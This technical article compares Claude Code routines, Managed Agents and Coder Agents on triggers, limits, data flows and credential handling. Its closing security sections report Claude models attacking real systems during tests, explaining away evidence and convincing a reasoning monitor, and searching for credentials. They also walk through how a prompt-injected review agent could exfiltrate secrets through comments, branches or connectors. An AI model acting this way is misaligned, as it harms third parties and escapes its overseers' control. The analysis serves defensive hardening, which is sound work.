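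The GitHub trigger responds to pull requests and releases. Filters narrow it by author, title, branch, label or draft status, and a pull request has to match all of them. For example, a team could limit a security review to pull requests from branches with "auth-provider" in the name. The pattern filter tests the whole field, so the pattern `hotfix` matches only a title that consists of that one word.

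Each GitHub event starts its own session. If a developer updates a pull request twice, two sessions review it, and they don't share conversation history.

### What a routine can do while nobody is watching

At launch, a routine never asked for approval during a run, but this changed over the summer. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans from 14 August, and new routine sessions in Anthropic's cloud now start in it too. In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. One block does not end the run, but after repeated blocks the session shows a permission prompt and waits for an answer, so an overnight job may still be unfinished in the morning.

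A new routine includes all of the owner's connectors unless the owner removes them, and Claude can use them to write as well as read. For example, if the owner once connected Slack, Linear and Google Drive for ordinary chats, every new routine gets access to all three by default. The environment's network rules do not restrict connectors, because connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. The default environment limits other traffic to an allowlist of package registries, cloud providers' APIs, container registries and common development sites. Requests to any other address fail with an error.

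By default, Claude pushes its changes to branches whose names begin with `claude/`. At launch this was a restriction that the owner could switch off for each repository, as Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* explained. Claude will now use another branch if the prompt tells it to. Anthropic advises owners to control pushes with GitHub's branch protection rules. Runs in Anthropic's cloud use the GitHub access that the owner connected, so a rule that the owner can bypass will not stop the routine.

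Everything a routine does appears under its owner's name. Its commits show the owner's GitHub account, and its Slack messages appear to come from the owner, who may have been away when Claude wrote them. A team's nightly job also depends on that one person. If the owner's GitHub connection expires, the routine skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns itself off.

The run history doesn't reliably show whether the work got done. "Succeeded" means that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure, and a green status meant much the same in earlier versions. If the network rules stopped Claude from reading the error logs, the run can still count as a success, and the problem appears only in the transcript. The owner can read the transcript or ask Claude Code why a run did nothing.

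### How many runs can start

At launch, Pro subscribers could run 5 routines a day, Max subscribers 15, and Team and Enterprise users 25, unless they paid for extra usage. An hourly routine needs 24 runs a day, so only the Team and Enterprise allowance covered one, with one run left over.

Anthropic still had a daily cap in July. The present limits are hourly, and *Claude Code Routines* gives the numbers:

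| How the run starts | Limit per hour | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule, including single runs | 100 per account | Further runs wait |
| API call | 30 per routine, 100 per account | Anthropic rejects the request and gives a time to retry |
| "Run now" button | 30 per routine, 100 per account | The button fails until the hour is over |
| GitHub event | Caps per routine and per account | Anthropic drops the event |

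API calls and the button share the allowance of 30 per routine. GitHub events beyond the cap are dropped, so a busy repository could have some pull requests that no agent has reviewed.

For most people, the hourly limits now matter less than the subscription's usage allowance. API calls could start 2,400 runs a day from one account, but each run draws on the same allowance as the owner's interactive work. When the allowance runs out, Anthropic rejects further runs until it resets, unless the organisation pays for more. A badly configured routine can therefore use up the allowance and stop its owner from using Claude Code.

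### Scheduled runs in Managed Agents

An application built on Managed Agents can start a session in response to any event its developers choose. To start sessions at fixed times, developers can use a scheduled deployment, which combines an agent, an environment, a first message and a cron schedule. Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments* gives the example of a compliance scan that runs every Friday at 8 p.m. New York time.

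Schedules can run as often as once a minute, and an organisation can have up to 1,000 of them. Anthropic delays each run by up to 15% of the interval, with a maximum of nine minutes, to spread the load. Unlike an ordinary session, a deployment keeps one version of its agent until somebody updates it, so a developer who improves the agent's prompt has to update the deployment as well.

Developers can set a budget for each run, and the session pauses when it reaches that amount. The budget does not limit total spending across runs, so an hourly job with a $20 budget could still spend $480 a day.

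The service records whether each attempt started a session. As with a routine, a session that started may still have failed at its task. If a rate limit prevents a session from starting, the service doesn't try again until the next scheduled time, which would leave two weeks between compliance scans unless somebody started one by hand. After an error that cannot resolve itself, such as a missing environment, the service pauses the deployment and notifies the customer's software.

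### Starting Coder Agents from other software

Software starts a Coder agent by sending a request to the Chats API with a user's session token. The request contains a prompt and the organisation, and can specify a model, MCP servers or an existing workspace. For automated jobs, Coder's *Migrate from the Tasks API to the Chats API* recommends creating the workspace first. Otherwise the agent picks the template, so a nightly job might not get the same kind of machine each night.

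Many of these requests come from continuous integration (CI) systems, which build and test code after each change. Coder supplies a ready-made step for GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. In Coder's example, somebody adds the label "coder" to an issue, and the step starts a chat with a prompt to read the issue, fix it and create a pull request. The step can also comment on the issue. Other CI systems can send the request directly, as can the company's existing scheduler for nightly jobs. A Slack bot could do the same, but the company would have to connect it to the API.

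In an automated job, the chat belongs to the user whose token the job uses. If ten colleagues each start a chat by labeling an issue, all ten chats run under that user's name. Coder advertises that every action traces back to the person who submitted the prompt, with no shared bot identity, but here the actions trace back to whoever supplied the token. A company could create a separate account for automation, but that account would be a shared bot identity in practice. Coder's API reference, *Chats*, now lists an owner field in the request, so Coder may be changing how it assigns ownership.

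Coder's main limit is the number of agents the licence allows to run at once, such as five on Premium. Further chats wait for a free slot. Queued chats have no separate status, so a script has to look up the chat and read its `queued_for_capacity` field. A chat can also stop with an error if it reaches a usage limit or the model provider's rate limit. A chat's status is "waiting" both after the agent finishes and after somebody interrupts it, so a script can't use that status to check whether the fix works.

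Nearly 70% of beta workloads came through the API, which Coder takes as a sign that agents are becoming infrastructure for automated development. Coder doesn't define a workload, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. One script that starts a chat for every failed test can easily create more chats than a team of developers typing their requests. The lack of usage-based limits during the beta probably also encouraged large automated jobs. Some API calls may have come from people typing requests, since a company can build its own chat window on top of the API. Some customers evidently automated a lot of work, but the figure doesn't show how many did or how much of the work was useful.

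### Repairing failed builds

A failed build suits an unattended agent because it comes with an error message, and the agent can check its repair by running the build again. Routines have no trigger for failed builds, so the CI system has to call the API. In an example from Anthropic, a GitHub Actions step runs only after a failure and sends the routine the workflow name, run number and branch. It does not send the error log, so Claude has to fetch the log or reproduce the failure unless the developer adds the log to the request.

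This arrangement could create a loop. If Claude's fix also breaks the build, the same step calls the routine again, which starts a new session without the previous session's context. The limit of 30 calls an hour would slow the loop but not stop it. A developer can prevent the loop by excluding `claude/` branches from the step.

It would be better for one session to follow the pull request until the build passes. At launch, Anthropic described GitHub routines as working this way, with comments and build failures going to the session that had already worked on the pull request. The current version starts a new session each time. Claude Code can still follow a pull request in one session outside routines. Anthropic describes tasks that check the pull request at intervals during an open session, and a feature called channels that lets a CI system send the failure to that session. Anthropic also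 added an `/autofix-pr` command in early April, according to jc-aiwiki's *Anthropic What's New*.

Coder's GitHub step can send a follow-up message to an existing chat, so a second failure can go to the agent that made the first repair, with the whole conversation still in context.

### From an alert to a draft pull request

Suppose that the login service starts crashing at night and a monitoring tool raises an alert. The company wants a draft pull request ready when the engineer on call starts looking at the problem. Anthropic recommends routines for this kind of work. The request to start one might look like this:

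```http
POST /v1/claude_code/routines/{routine ID}/fire
Authorization: Bearer {routine token}
anthropic-version: 2026-10-21
Content-Type: application/json

{"text": "Alert 812: login service crashing since 02:14. Stack trace: ..."}
```

For Coder Agents, the request goes to the company's own Coder server:

```http
POST /api/v2/chats
Coder-Session-Token: {user's token}
Content-Type: application/json

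{
  "organization_id": "{organisation ID}",
  "workspace_id": "{workspace ID}",
  "labels": {"alert": "812"},
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Find the cause of this alert, fix it and open a draft pull request. Login service crashing since 02:14. Stack trace: ..."
  }]
}
```

The request to Anthropic contains only the alert, because the instructions are in the saved prompt. Anthropic labels the alert as untrusted data in case somebody steals the token. Claude treats the alert as background unless the saved prompt explicitly mentions it, and follows instructions in it only if the prompt says to. The request to Coder contains both the instructions and the alert.

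A monitoring tool may not be able to send either request directly. The routine's API ignores every field except `text`, so an alert in the tool's own format would start a session that doesn't include the alert. Unless the tool lets users change the format, the company needs a small program to convert it.

After that, the two agents do much the same work: they compare the stack trace with recent commits to find the cause, repair and test the code, and open the draft pull request. The circumstances differ:

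| | Claude Code routine | Coder Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Where commands run | A sandbox on Anthropic's servers, with a fresh copy of the repository | The chosen workspace on the company's infrastructure |
| Whose run it is | The routine's owner | The user whose token started the chat |
| Name on the pull request | The owner's GitHub account | The account behind the workspace's Git credentials |
| Access to more logs | Through a connector or an address on the allowlist | Anything the workspace's network can reach |
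| What comes back at once | A session ID and a link to the session | A chat record with an ID and a status |

In Coder Agents, the chat and the pull request can be under different names. Coder suggests giving agent workspaces a Git token with narrower permissions, or a service account (an account for software rather than a person). With a service account, the pull request might come from that account while the chat belongs to an engineer.

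In both cases, the engineer on call finds a draft pull request in the morning. The routine's owner can open the session, see what Claude did and continue the conversation. In Coder, the chat shows whether the pull request is still a draft, how many lines it changes and whether anybody has approved it. The chat's owner can also finish the repair in the workspace.

If the alert repeats every five minutes until six o'clock, the routine receives 12 calls an hour, well under its limit. By six, more than 40 sessions will have started, and many of them may have opened pull requests for the same bug. To avoid these duplicates, the program that forwards alerts to the routine has to record which ones it has already sent. If it forwards them to Coder Agents instead, it can search for a chat labelled with the alert's number and send the new details there.

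## What can stay inside the customer's network?

To fix the login crash, an agent needs a copy of the code, a machine to run the tests and a model. Both companies now let customers keep the code and the test machine in their own networks. The model is harder to bring inside, because Anthropic offers Claude only on its own servers or those of a large cloud company.

The agent sends that model every file it reads as part of the conversation, but not the files it never opens. Moving the sandbox into the customer's network therefore keeps most of a large repository there during any one task, but the code the agent works on still leaves. An agent that works on the same repository every night could eventually send out a large part of it.

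### Self-hosted sandboxes

To use self-hosted sandboxes with Managed Agents, the customer installs a program called a worker, and Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how it takes part in a session:

1. The customer's application creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
2. The worker asks Anthropic's servers for work, claims the session and downloads the agent's skills and memory.
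3. The loop calls Claude. When Claude returns a tool call, the worker runs it locally.
4. The worker sends the result to Anthropic, and the loop includes it in the next request to Claude.

The worker makes only outgoing connections, so the customer does not have to open its firewall to Anthropic. If no worker is running, the session waits in the queue.

Anthropic copies the repository into sandboxes it hosts, but not into self-hosted ones. For a self-hosted sandbox, the API rejects any session request that includes a GitHub repository or an uploaded file. The customer has to put the code in the sandbox itself, so the Git credentials can stay with the customer too. Anthropic's vaults still hold the credentials for MCP tools.

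Anthropic also keeps the session's transcript until the customer deletes it. It stores the agent's memory too, including earlier versions, and the sandbox gets only a working copy. If the agent saves a note on how the login service checks passwords, Anthropic stores that note. The worker deletes the working copy when the session ends, but Anthropic's *Security model* warns that a worker that stops abruptly can leave it behind.

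With this feature, the worker returns the contents of every file the agent reads, so the statement in Anthropic's May announcement that "files and repositories don't leave" is true only of the repository as a whole. According to the same announcement, customers can also rent the sandbox from Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal or Vercel instead of running it themselves, which puts the code on a third company's machines, outside the customer's network.

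### MCP tunnels

An agent may also need tools outside the sandbox, such as an MCP server that queries a company's customer database. Because the agent loop runs at Anthropic, it could normally call that server only if the company gave the server a public address.

An MCP tunnel removes the need for one. The company installs a small gateway inside its network, which opens a single outbound connection to Anthropic. The agent's requests come back through that connection. Coder's workspace daemon connects to the control plane the same way.

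The database stays inside the customer's network, but the results of the agent's queries leave it. If the agent asks for the last 50 failed logins, those 50 records become part of the conversation, perhaps with customers' email addresses. The tunnel's encryption protects the records from outsiders in transit but doesn't hide them from Anthropic, which has to pass them to Claude. A company that wants to send less has to limit what its MCP server returns.

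Tunnels and self-hosted sandboxes work independently. An agent in Anthropic's sandbox can use a tunnel, and one in a self-hosted sandbox can use public MCP servers. A company that already runs a worker may not need a tunnel, because the worker can offer an internal MCP server's functions as custom tools, though the results still go to Anthropic, as they do with a tunnel.

### Self-hosted environments for Claude Code

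Claude Code has a separate option called a self-hosted environment, which is a named group of the customer's machines, each with a runner installed. The name is confusing because an environment in Managed Agents is the configuration of a sandbox. Developers select a self-hosted environment when they start a session, and routines can use one too, so the nightly bug fix can run inside the company's network.

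According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, when a runner claims a session from Anthropic's queue, it clones the repository and starts a Claude Code process on the customer's host. That process makes the model calls, so the agent loop runs on the customer's side, unlike with a self-hosted sandbox. If the runner stops contacting Anthropic for about 60 seconds, it loses its claim, and Anthropic can give the session to another runner.

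The repository, the build output, the secrets and any files the session creates or changes stay on the customer's machines. The prompts, replies and tool results go to Anthropic in a stream of events. Anthropic stores the transcript so that a developer can start a session in a browser and continue it on a phone. It also runs the queue and the claude.ai interface.

Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* lists compliance among the reasons to self-host because source code stays on the customer's infrastructure, but it also discloses that tool results, which go to Anthropic, "can include code that Claude reads". The promise about secrets has a similar gap. If Claude runs a command that lists the machine's settings, any password among them goes to Anthropic in the tool result.

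Git traffic can also pass through Anthropic. By default, the runner connects directly to the company's Git host with credentials the company supplies. A company that does not want Git credentials on its runners can use Anthropic's Git proxy instead, but then all traffic for repositories on github.com goes through Anthropic's servers. That includes the initial clone, so even files that Claude never opens pass through those servers.

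### Inference through Bedrock or Google Cloud

A company can configure its runners to send model requests to its own Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud account. Anthropic says that even then it receives every session's event stream, including the prompts, responses and tool results. Two outside companies therefore receive the conversation: the cloud provider, which runs the model, and Anthropic, which keeps the transcript.

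This set-up suits a company that needs its model requests to go through its own cloud account, but it does not keep the company's code from Anthropic. Also, files that people attach in claude.ai do not reach the session, and web search does not work on Bedrock.

Administrators have to configure every runner in the environment the same way, because a paused session can resume on a different runner. If that runner lacks the cloud settings, the session's model requests go to Anthropic's API.

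### Running the whole Managed Agents service

When self-hosted sandboxes launched in May, The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* noted that Anthropic was not giving customers full control of the agent. The private beta that opened in November gives them much more control. The customer runs the server that contains the agent loop, a PostgreSQL database for the session history, and the workers that execute commands. Credentials can stay in the customer's own secrets manager. Cornelißen adds, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Anthropic has no remote access to the server or its logs.

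Model requests can go to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, directly or through the customer's own gateway. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, found that the server connects only to destinations the customer configures, which include Anthropic only if the customer uses Anthropic's own API. So with Bedrock, Anthropic receives no event stream and stores no transcript, which a self-hosted environment for Claude Code cannot offer. Vonk worked from the documentation and did not run the software, so this describes the intended design rather than measured traffic.

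The conversation still goes to whichever company runs the model. A customer can use an allowlist to restrict which hosts an agent's commands may contact, but as Vonk notes, this does not limit what the server sends to the model.

When a customer uses Anthropic's API, the customer's server also sends three identifiers with every request, for the session, the agent and the environment. The identifiers contain no names or content, although they reveal when the server created them. Customers cannot turn them off, but the server does not send them to other providers.

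According to Cornelißen, the self-hosted service also lacks some of the hosted one's features, including scheduled deployments and webhooks (automatic notifications to the customer's software). A company that wants a compliance scan every Friday would have to start it from its own scheduler.

### Coder Agents with an outside model

With Coder Agents, whether the conversation stays inside the customer's network depends on where the model runs. According to Coder's documentation, the agent loop "calls out to your configured LLM provider for inference", so with an outside provider the crash report, the faulty file and the test output leave the network.

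Several websites reported the opposite when the beta came out. Claw Times wrote that source code and prompts stay within the network perimeter. BriefGlance's *Coder Launches Self-Hosted AI Agents to Secure Enterprise Coding Workflows* went further, saying that companies could use any AI model while keeping prompts and "model interactions" inside. A company that chooses GPT or Claude cannot keep them inside. The websites were probably repeating Coder's May press release, which made a similar claim about prompts. TechIntelPro mentioned self-hosted models, but it also listed air-gapped operation with any model provider, which is impossible if the provider is on the internet.

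Coder (2026) made a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that planning, orchestration and execution happen in the customer's environment, with no intermediary between the customer and the model provider. The claim about planning is overstated when an outside model decides each next step. The lack of an intermediary is important, though, because the control plane contacts the provider directly and only one outside company has to receive the conversation. For a company that uses Claude through Bedrock, Coder Agents and the self-hosted version of Managed Agents put the data in almost the same places.

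To keep everything inside its network, the company also has to run the model itself and connect to it through the "OpenAI Compatible" option described earlier. In an air-gapped network, the Git server and any MCP tools also have to be internal, and web search is unavailable. A model that the company can host itself may not be good enough for the work.

A company without an air gap can accidentally send conversations outside its network if it enables both an internal and an outside model. For example, if an administrator has assigned summaries to the outside model, summarizing a chat on the internal model could send out the chat's whole history. An administrator who wants prompts to stay inside should remove the outside providers, or at least block the control plane's connections to them.

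### Agent Relay

Coder also sells a split arrangement of its own, Agent Relay. With Cursor's cloud agent, the steps are as follows:

1. A developer opens Cursor, selects a pool of machines that the company has connected, and starts an agent.
2. Agent Relay, a small program on the company's infrastructure, claims the request and looks for a Coder user with the same email address.
3. It has the Coder control plane build a workspace for that user from the pool's template.
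4. A Cursor worker in the workspace connects to Cursor's servers and runs the agent's tool calls.
5. When the worker releases the session, Agent Relay deletes the workspace.

Agent Relay is close to a self-hosted sandbox for Managed Agents, because Cursor runs the agent loop and handles inference. Coder (2026) advertised in its press release that organisations could run Cursor's agents "entirely on their own infrastructure", but the next paragraph contradicts this by explaining that Cursor continues to run the loop, including inference and planning. Coder's documentation states more clearly that Agent Relay does not make sessions air-gapped, because the workspaces have to reach the provider's API.

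When a Cursor agent runs in a Coder workspace, any code it reads can leave the customer's network through the connections the agent needs. According to Coder's set-up instructions, *Agent Relay for Cursor*, the workspace must have access to several Cursor addresses and to a Cursor storage area on Amazon's servers, presumably for files the agent produces. Coder's *Introducing Agent Relay* (2026) leaves these connections out of its example of a bank whose security team will not let source code go to the vendor's cloud. The bank's firewall lets the workspace reach only the internal Git host and artifact registry (a store for built software), so the Cursor worker could not reach Cursor.

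Cursor may also be able to reach the code through its own source-control integration. Administrators have to connect this integration to every repository that developers will select. The workspace uses separate Git credentials, which Coder can supply from the developer's linked account. A bank that wants to keep its code from Cursor would therefore have to check what the integration can read as well as what the workspace sends.

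By default, the worker waits an hour for a follow-up message, then exits, and Agent Relay deletes the workspace. If the developer writes again after that, the agent still has the conversation but starts with a clean disk, and any work it had not pushed is lost.

Coder has since added support for Claude Code through Anthropic's self-hosted environments. The Coder workspace acts as the runner, so the Claude Code process and its loop run inside the workspace, while Anthropic receives and stores the conversation. A company can use Coder to manage the machines for Claude Code sessions, but doing so doesn't change what Anthropic receives.

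### Where the data goes

The table lists the arrangements roughly in order of how much the customer runs. "Source files" means the full copy of the repository. Anything the agent reads from it also enters the conversation. Adding an MCP tunnel sends internal tool results to Anthropic but moves none of the other parts.

| Arrangement | Source files | Who receives the conversation | Credentials for tools and code | Stored transcript | Inference |
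|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents or routines, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Managed Agents with a self-hosted sandbox | Customer or sandbox provider | Anthropic | Customer for the sandbox, Anthropic for vaults | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Cursor through Agent Relay | Customer | Cursor | Customer for the workspace, Cursor for its repository integration | Cursor | Cursor's cloud service |
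| Claude Code in a self-hosted environment | Customer | Anthropic | Customer for Git and internal services | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| The same, with Bedrock or Google Cloud | Customer | Anthropic and the cloud provider | Customer for Git and internal services | Anthropic | Cloud provider |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Customer | Model provider | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or a cloud provider |
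| Coder Agents with an outside model | Customer | Model provider | Customer | Customer | Model provider |
| Coder Agents, air-gapped with the customer's own model | Customer | Nobody outside | Customer | Customer | Customer |

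## Which arrangement better limits the damage from a hijacked or reckless agent?

An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, and an agent can also do damage on its own by pursuing its task in ways nobody approved. The damage depends on what the agent can read, what it can change and where it can send information. A Coder workspace with a tightly restricted network gives a hijacked agent the fewest ways to send data out. Anthropic's hosted sandboxes protect credentials better by default. A self-hosted Claude Code environment can be safer or more dangerous than the hosted default, depending on how carefully the customer sets it up.

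### Prompt injection

No arrangement's design rules out prompt injection, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Real attacks seem to be rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched 142.7 million public GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden from people but visible to agents. It found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. The count excludes attacks in visible text and anything in private repositories. The attackers had chosen their targets. More than half aimed at agents that a project uses to sort issues, review pull requests or run builds, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields.

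The researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no attack worked once the researchers removed the hidden comments. A company that sends an issue's text to an agent through an API can remove such comments first, but removing them doesn't help if the agent later fetches the original from GitHub.

Attacks that researchers write for laboratory tests succeed much more often. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports success rates from 41% to 84% for 314 attacks placed in rule files, which hold standing instructions for a coding assistant. This is an easy case for the attacker because assistants are supposed to obey rule files. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also old now.

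For *Beyond the Payload* (2026), researchers hid attacks in a repository's configuration or test files and then gave agents ordinary jobs. They recorded how often each attack succeeded and how often the agent raised an alert:

| Agent and model | Preparing the environment: attack succeeded | Preparing the environment: agent raised an alert | Running tests: attack succeeded | Running tests: agent raised an alert |
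|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 33.3% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% | 7.5% |

With the same model, GPT-5.4, the attack in the test files succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode, so the agent loop matters as well as the model. The wording of the request also matters, since Claude Code's alert rate fell from 38.9% to about 14% when the researchers asked it more vaguely to prepare the environment. In an unattended run, an alert helps only if somebody reads it before merging the work.

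*CARI* (2026) also shows the effect of the loop, using attacks that reach the agent while it works. These attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.0% of the time in mini-swe-agent, a minimal research agent, but 58.7% of the time in Claude Code. Attempts to plant a fake login key failed every time in Claude Code and Codex, while attempts to make them install an untrusted package succeeded at least 93.3% of the time. The blocked attacks used openly suspicious commands, so the products may have reacted to the wording rather than the action.

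None of these figures comes from Coder's loop or from Managed Agents, so they can't show which product resists hijacking better. Claude Code's results may not apply to a company that uses Claude through Coder Agents.

Configuration can reduce the number of hostile texts that start a run. A routine's owner can filter pull requests by author so that only colleagues' requests trigger the routine. In Coder's GitHub example, somebody has to label an issue before the agent starts, which gives them a chance to read the issue first, though they will not see hidden text.

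### Stolen credentials

Coder's workspaces contain no model keys by design, at least for Coder's own agent, so neither a hijacked agent nor a malicious package can steal one there. Coder advertises this as closing a critical route for theft, but a thief with a model key can mainly run up a bill, while one with a Git token may be able to read or change the company's code.

Coder's *Architecture* places Git authentication in the control plane, but commits and pushes happen in the workspace. The document doesn't say whether other code in the workspace can read the token that a push needs. Administrators should assume it can, and limit the token to the repositories the agent works on.

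Anthropic's hosted Managed Agents keep the Git token away from the agent, and MCP credentials stay in the vault. With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer becomes responsible for protecting the Git credential. VentureBeat described self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels as moving control of credentials out of the agent and to the network boundary. For Git, a careless customer could do the opposite by putting a token in a sandbox that previously had none.

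Self-hosted environments for Claude Code carry a similar risk. In its instructions for operators, Anthropic warns that Claude can use any GitHub credential a session can read, with all the access it grants. Anthropic's Git proxy avoids this by keeping the GitHub token with Anthropic and giving the session a short-lived token that works only for the session's repositories and cannot delete branches, but the code then travels through Anthropic. Routines on Anthropic's own servers appear to use a similar proxy, since the instructions refer to one for the rules on branches.

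| Where commands run | Where the Git credential is | What code in the sandbox could take |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Agents, hosted sandbox | Anthropic's credential store | No token, according to Anthropic |
| Routine on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Apparently no GitHub token |
| Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Wherever the customer puts it | The token, if it is in the sandbox |
| Self-hosted environment, company's own credentials | The runner's image or a script that issues one per session | The token |
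| Self-hosted environment, Anthropic's Git proxy | Anthropic | The short-lived session token |
| Coder workspace | Control plane, for use in the workspace | Probably the token |

A runner's machine can hold other credentials. If a company keeps a fixed group of runners, each host stores a secret that code in any session can read. The secret lets anyone who has it register new runners and pick up any session waiting in that environment. Anthropic recommends starting runners on demand instead, which keeps the secret on a separate machine. On a rented cloud server, a session may also be able to request the server's cloud credentials unless the operator blocks the address that issues them.

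A stolen employee account gives a thief different access in each product. Any member of a company's Anthropic organisation can start a session in any of its self-hosted environments. If an owner also routes Slack channels to an environment, everyone in the Slack workspace can start sessions there by default, even without a Claude account. A Coder agent can use only the workspaces of the user who started the chat, so the thief gets that user's access but not other people's machines.

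No arrangement stops a hijacked agent from misusing access it legitimately has. An agent that can push code can push harmful code even if it never sees the token.

### Data sent out of the network

By default, a routine on Anthropic's servers has stricter network rules than a Coder workspace, but an administrator can reverse this by limiting the workspace's network access to the control plane and the Git server. Coder recommends separate templates with stricter rules for agents.

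In a self-hosted environment, Anthropic's software cannot enforce the customer's network rules or check that they exist. Anthropic tells operators to block all outgoing traffic at their own boundary, except to the few addresses that sessions need. Claude can run shell commands, including ones that contact outside servers, without anyone's approval.

Sandbox rules do not cover tools that run outside the sandbox, such as a routine's connectors. If a company enables connectors in a self-hosted environment, the connectors use an Anthropic address that the runner also needs, so a firewall that filters by address cannot block them without disrupting the runner. In Coder Agents, the model provider runs web searches, so they still work when the workspace has no internet access.

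A hijacked Coder agent might also get around the rules by creating another workspace. It can choose any template available to its user, and an ordinary developer template probably has wider network access. Administrators should exclude the agent from every template that lacks the strict rules.

An allowlist does not control what happens at a permitted address. The default list for routines includes cloud providers' APIs, for example, and an attacker can rent storage from the same provider. Data can also leave through the Git server in every arrangement, because an agent that can push a branch can put stolen text in it.

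### One attack in four arrangements

Suppose a company has a public repository and an agent that reviews each new pull request. An outsider opens one with instructions hidden in a comment to collect passwords and internal documents and put them where the outsider can read them. Suppose also that the model follows the instructions and no safeguard stops it.

In **a routine with default settings**, a hijacked agent can read the repository, any keys in the environment variables and everything the owner's connectors can open, perhaps including Google Drive. It can also post in Slack under the owner's name. It can leak what it finds without getting around the network rules, by writing the text into a public review comment. Auto mode might block some of these steps, but the owner shouldn't rely on it.

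**A hardened routine** has only the connectors it needs, a shorter allowlist, and no secrets in its environment variables. GitHub's branch rules protect the main branch. The agent can still publish a comment, but it has little to reveal except code that is already public. The owner loses some convenience because a routine without a Slack connector can't announce its reviews in Slack.

**A self-hosted environment** gives the agent everything it had in Anthropic's cloud without the restrictions, and may also expose internal services and credentials on the runner. Anthropic recommends a new container for each session, but its sample set-ups for Kubernetes and Docker Compose run up to four of one user's sessions in the same container, so a hijacked review could interfere with that user's other work. Separate containers, the Git proxy and blocked outgoing traffic bring a self-hosted environment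 much closer to the hardened routine.

**A network-isolated Coder workspace** can connect only to the control plane and the Git server. The agent can read the workspace's files, including a developer's unfinished work if the chat uses an existing workspace. Since this repository is public, the agent can still push what it finds there for the outsider to see. With an internal Git server, the outsider could neither open the pull request nor read the branch.

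| Arrangement | What the agent could read | What it could change | How it could send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, default settings | Repository, environment variables, connected services | `claude/` branches by default, connected services | Comments, branches, connectors, allowed addresses |
| Hardened routine | Repository | `claude/` branches | Comments, branches |
| Self-hosted environment, before hardening | Repository, runner's files and credentials, internal services | Anything those credentials allow | Comments, branches, any address the company's network permits |
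| Network-isolated Coder workspace | Workspace files, perhaps the user's other workspaces | Branches the Git token allows | Git server, any outside tools an administrator has enabled |

An alert can still carry hostile text to an agent that works on an internal repository. An outsider could type the text into the username field of a login page, and the monitoring tool might copy it into the alert when the login fails. Anthropic marks text sent to a routine's API as untrusted, which gives Claude some warning. In the earlier example, the Coder request puts the company's instructions and the alert in one message, so the company would have to separate them itself.

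In all four arrangements, the attacker could also ask the agent for something that involves no stolen data, such as a favourable review of a harmful change. Pushing a branch may start the company's build system, which often holds stronger credentials than the agent's sandbox. Companies therefore need a person to approve agents' changes, and should not give builds of unreviewed branches access to deployment keys.

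### An agent that exceeds its task

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases on 30 July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth and assessed why the models did this. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

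In each test, Claude's task was to find secret information on a target machine in a fictional scenario. Claude was told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems. They were still trying to complete the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. It attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that the systems were real.

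Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The sentence in the prompt didn't restrict the models, but a working network block would have stopped them. A company's strict Coder template or default-deny firewall could be misconfigured in a similar way, so an administrator should try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox before connecting an agent to anything important.

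Clearer instructions help some models. None of the prompts stated which systems were within the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attacks were unauthorised, but Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. In a simulated version of its test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

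Auto mode's checks, which also apply to new routine sessions in Anthropic's cloud, would have blocked two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Coder's *Architecture* describes no second model that checks the agent's actions, so a Coder customer depends more on permissions and network rules.

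These tests are an extreme case because the prompts asked the models to attack a target, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched a machine for users' credentials, and an agent that lacked permission to finish a bug fix might do the same.

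A correct configuration isn't enough if it allows too much. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions too.

### A breach of whoever runs the control plane

Anthropic holds many companies' transcripts and credentials through its hosted products. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in October 2026, AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' sales, HR and IT software. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. Its agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

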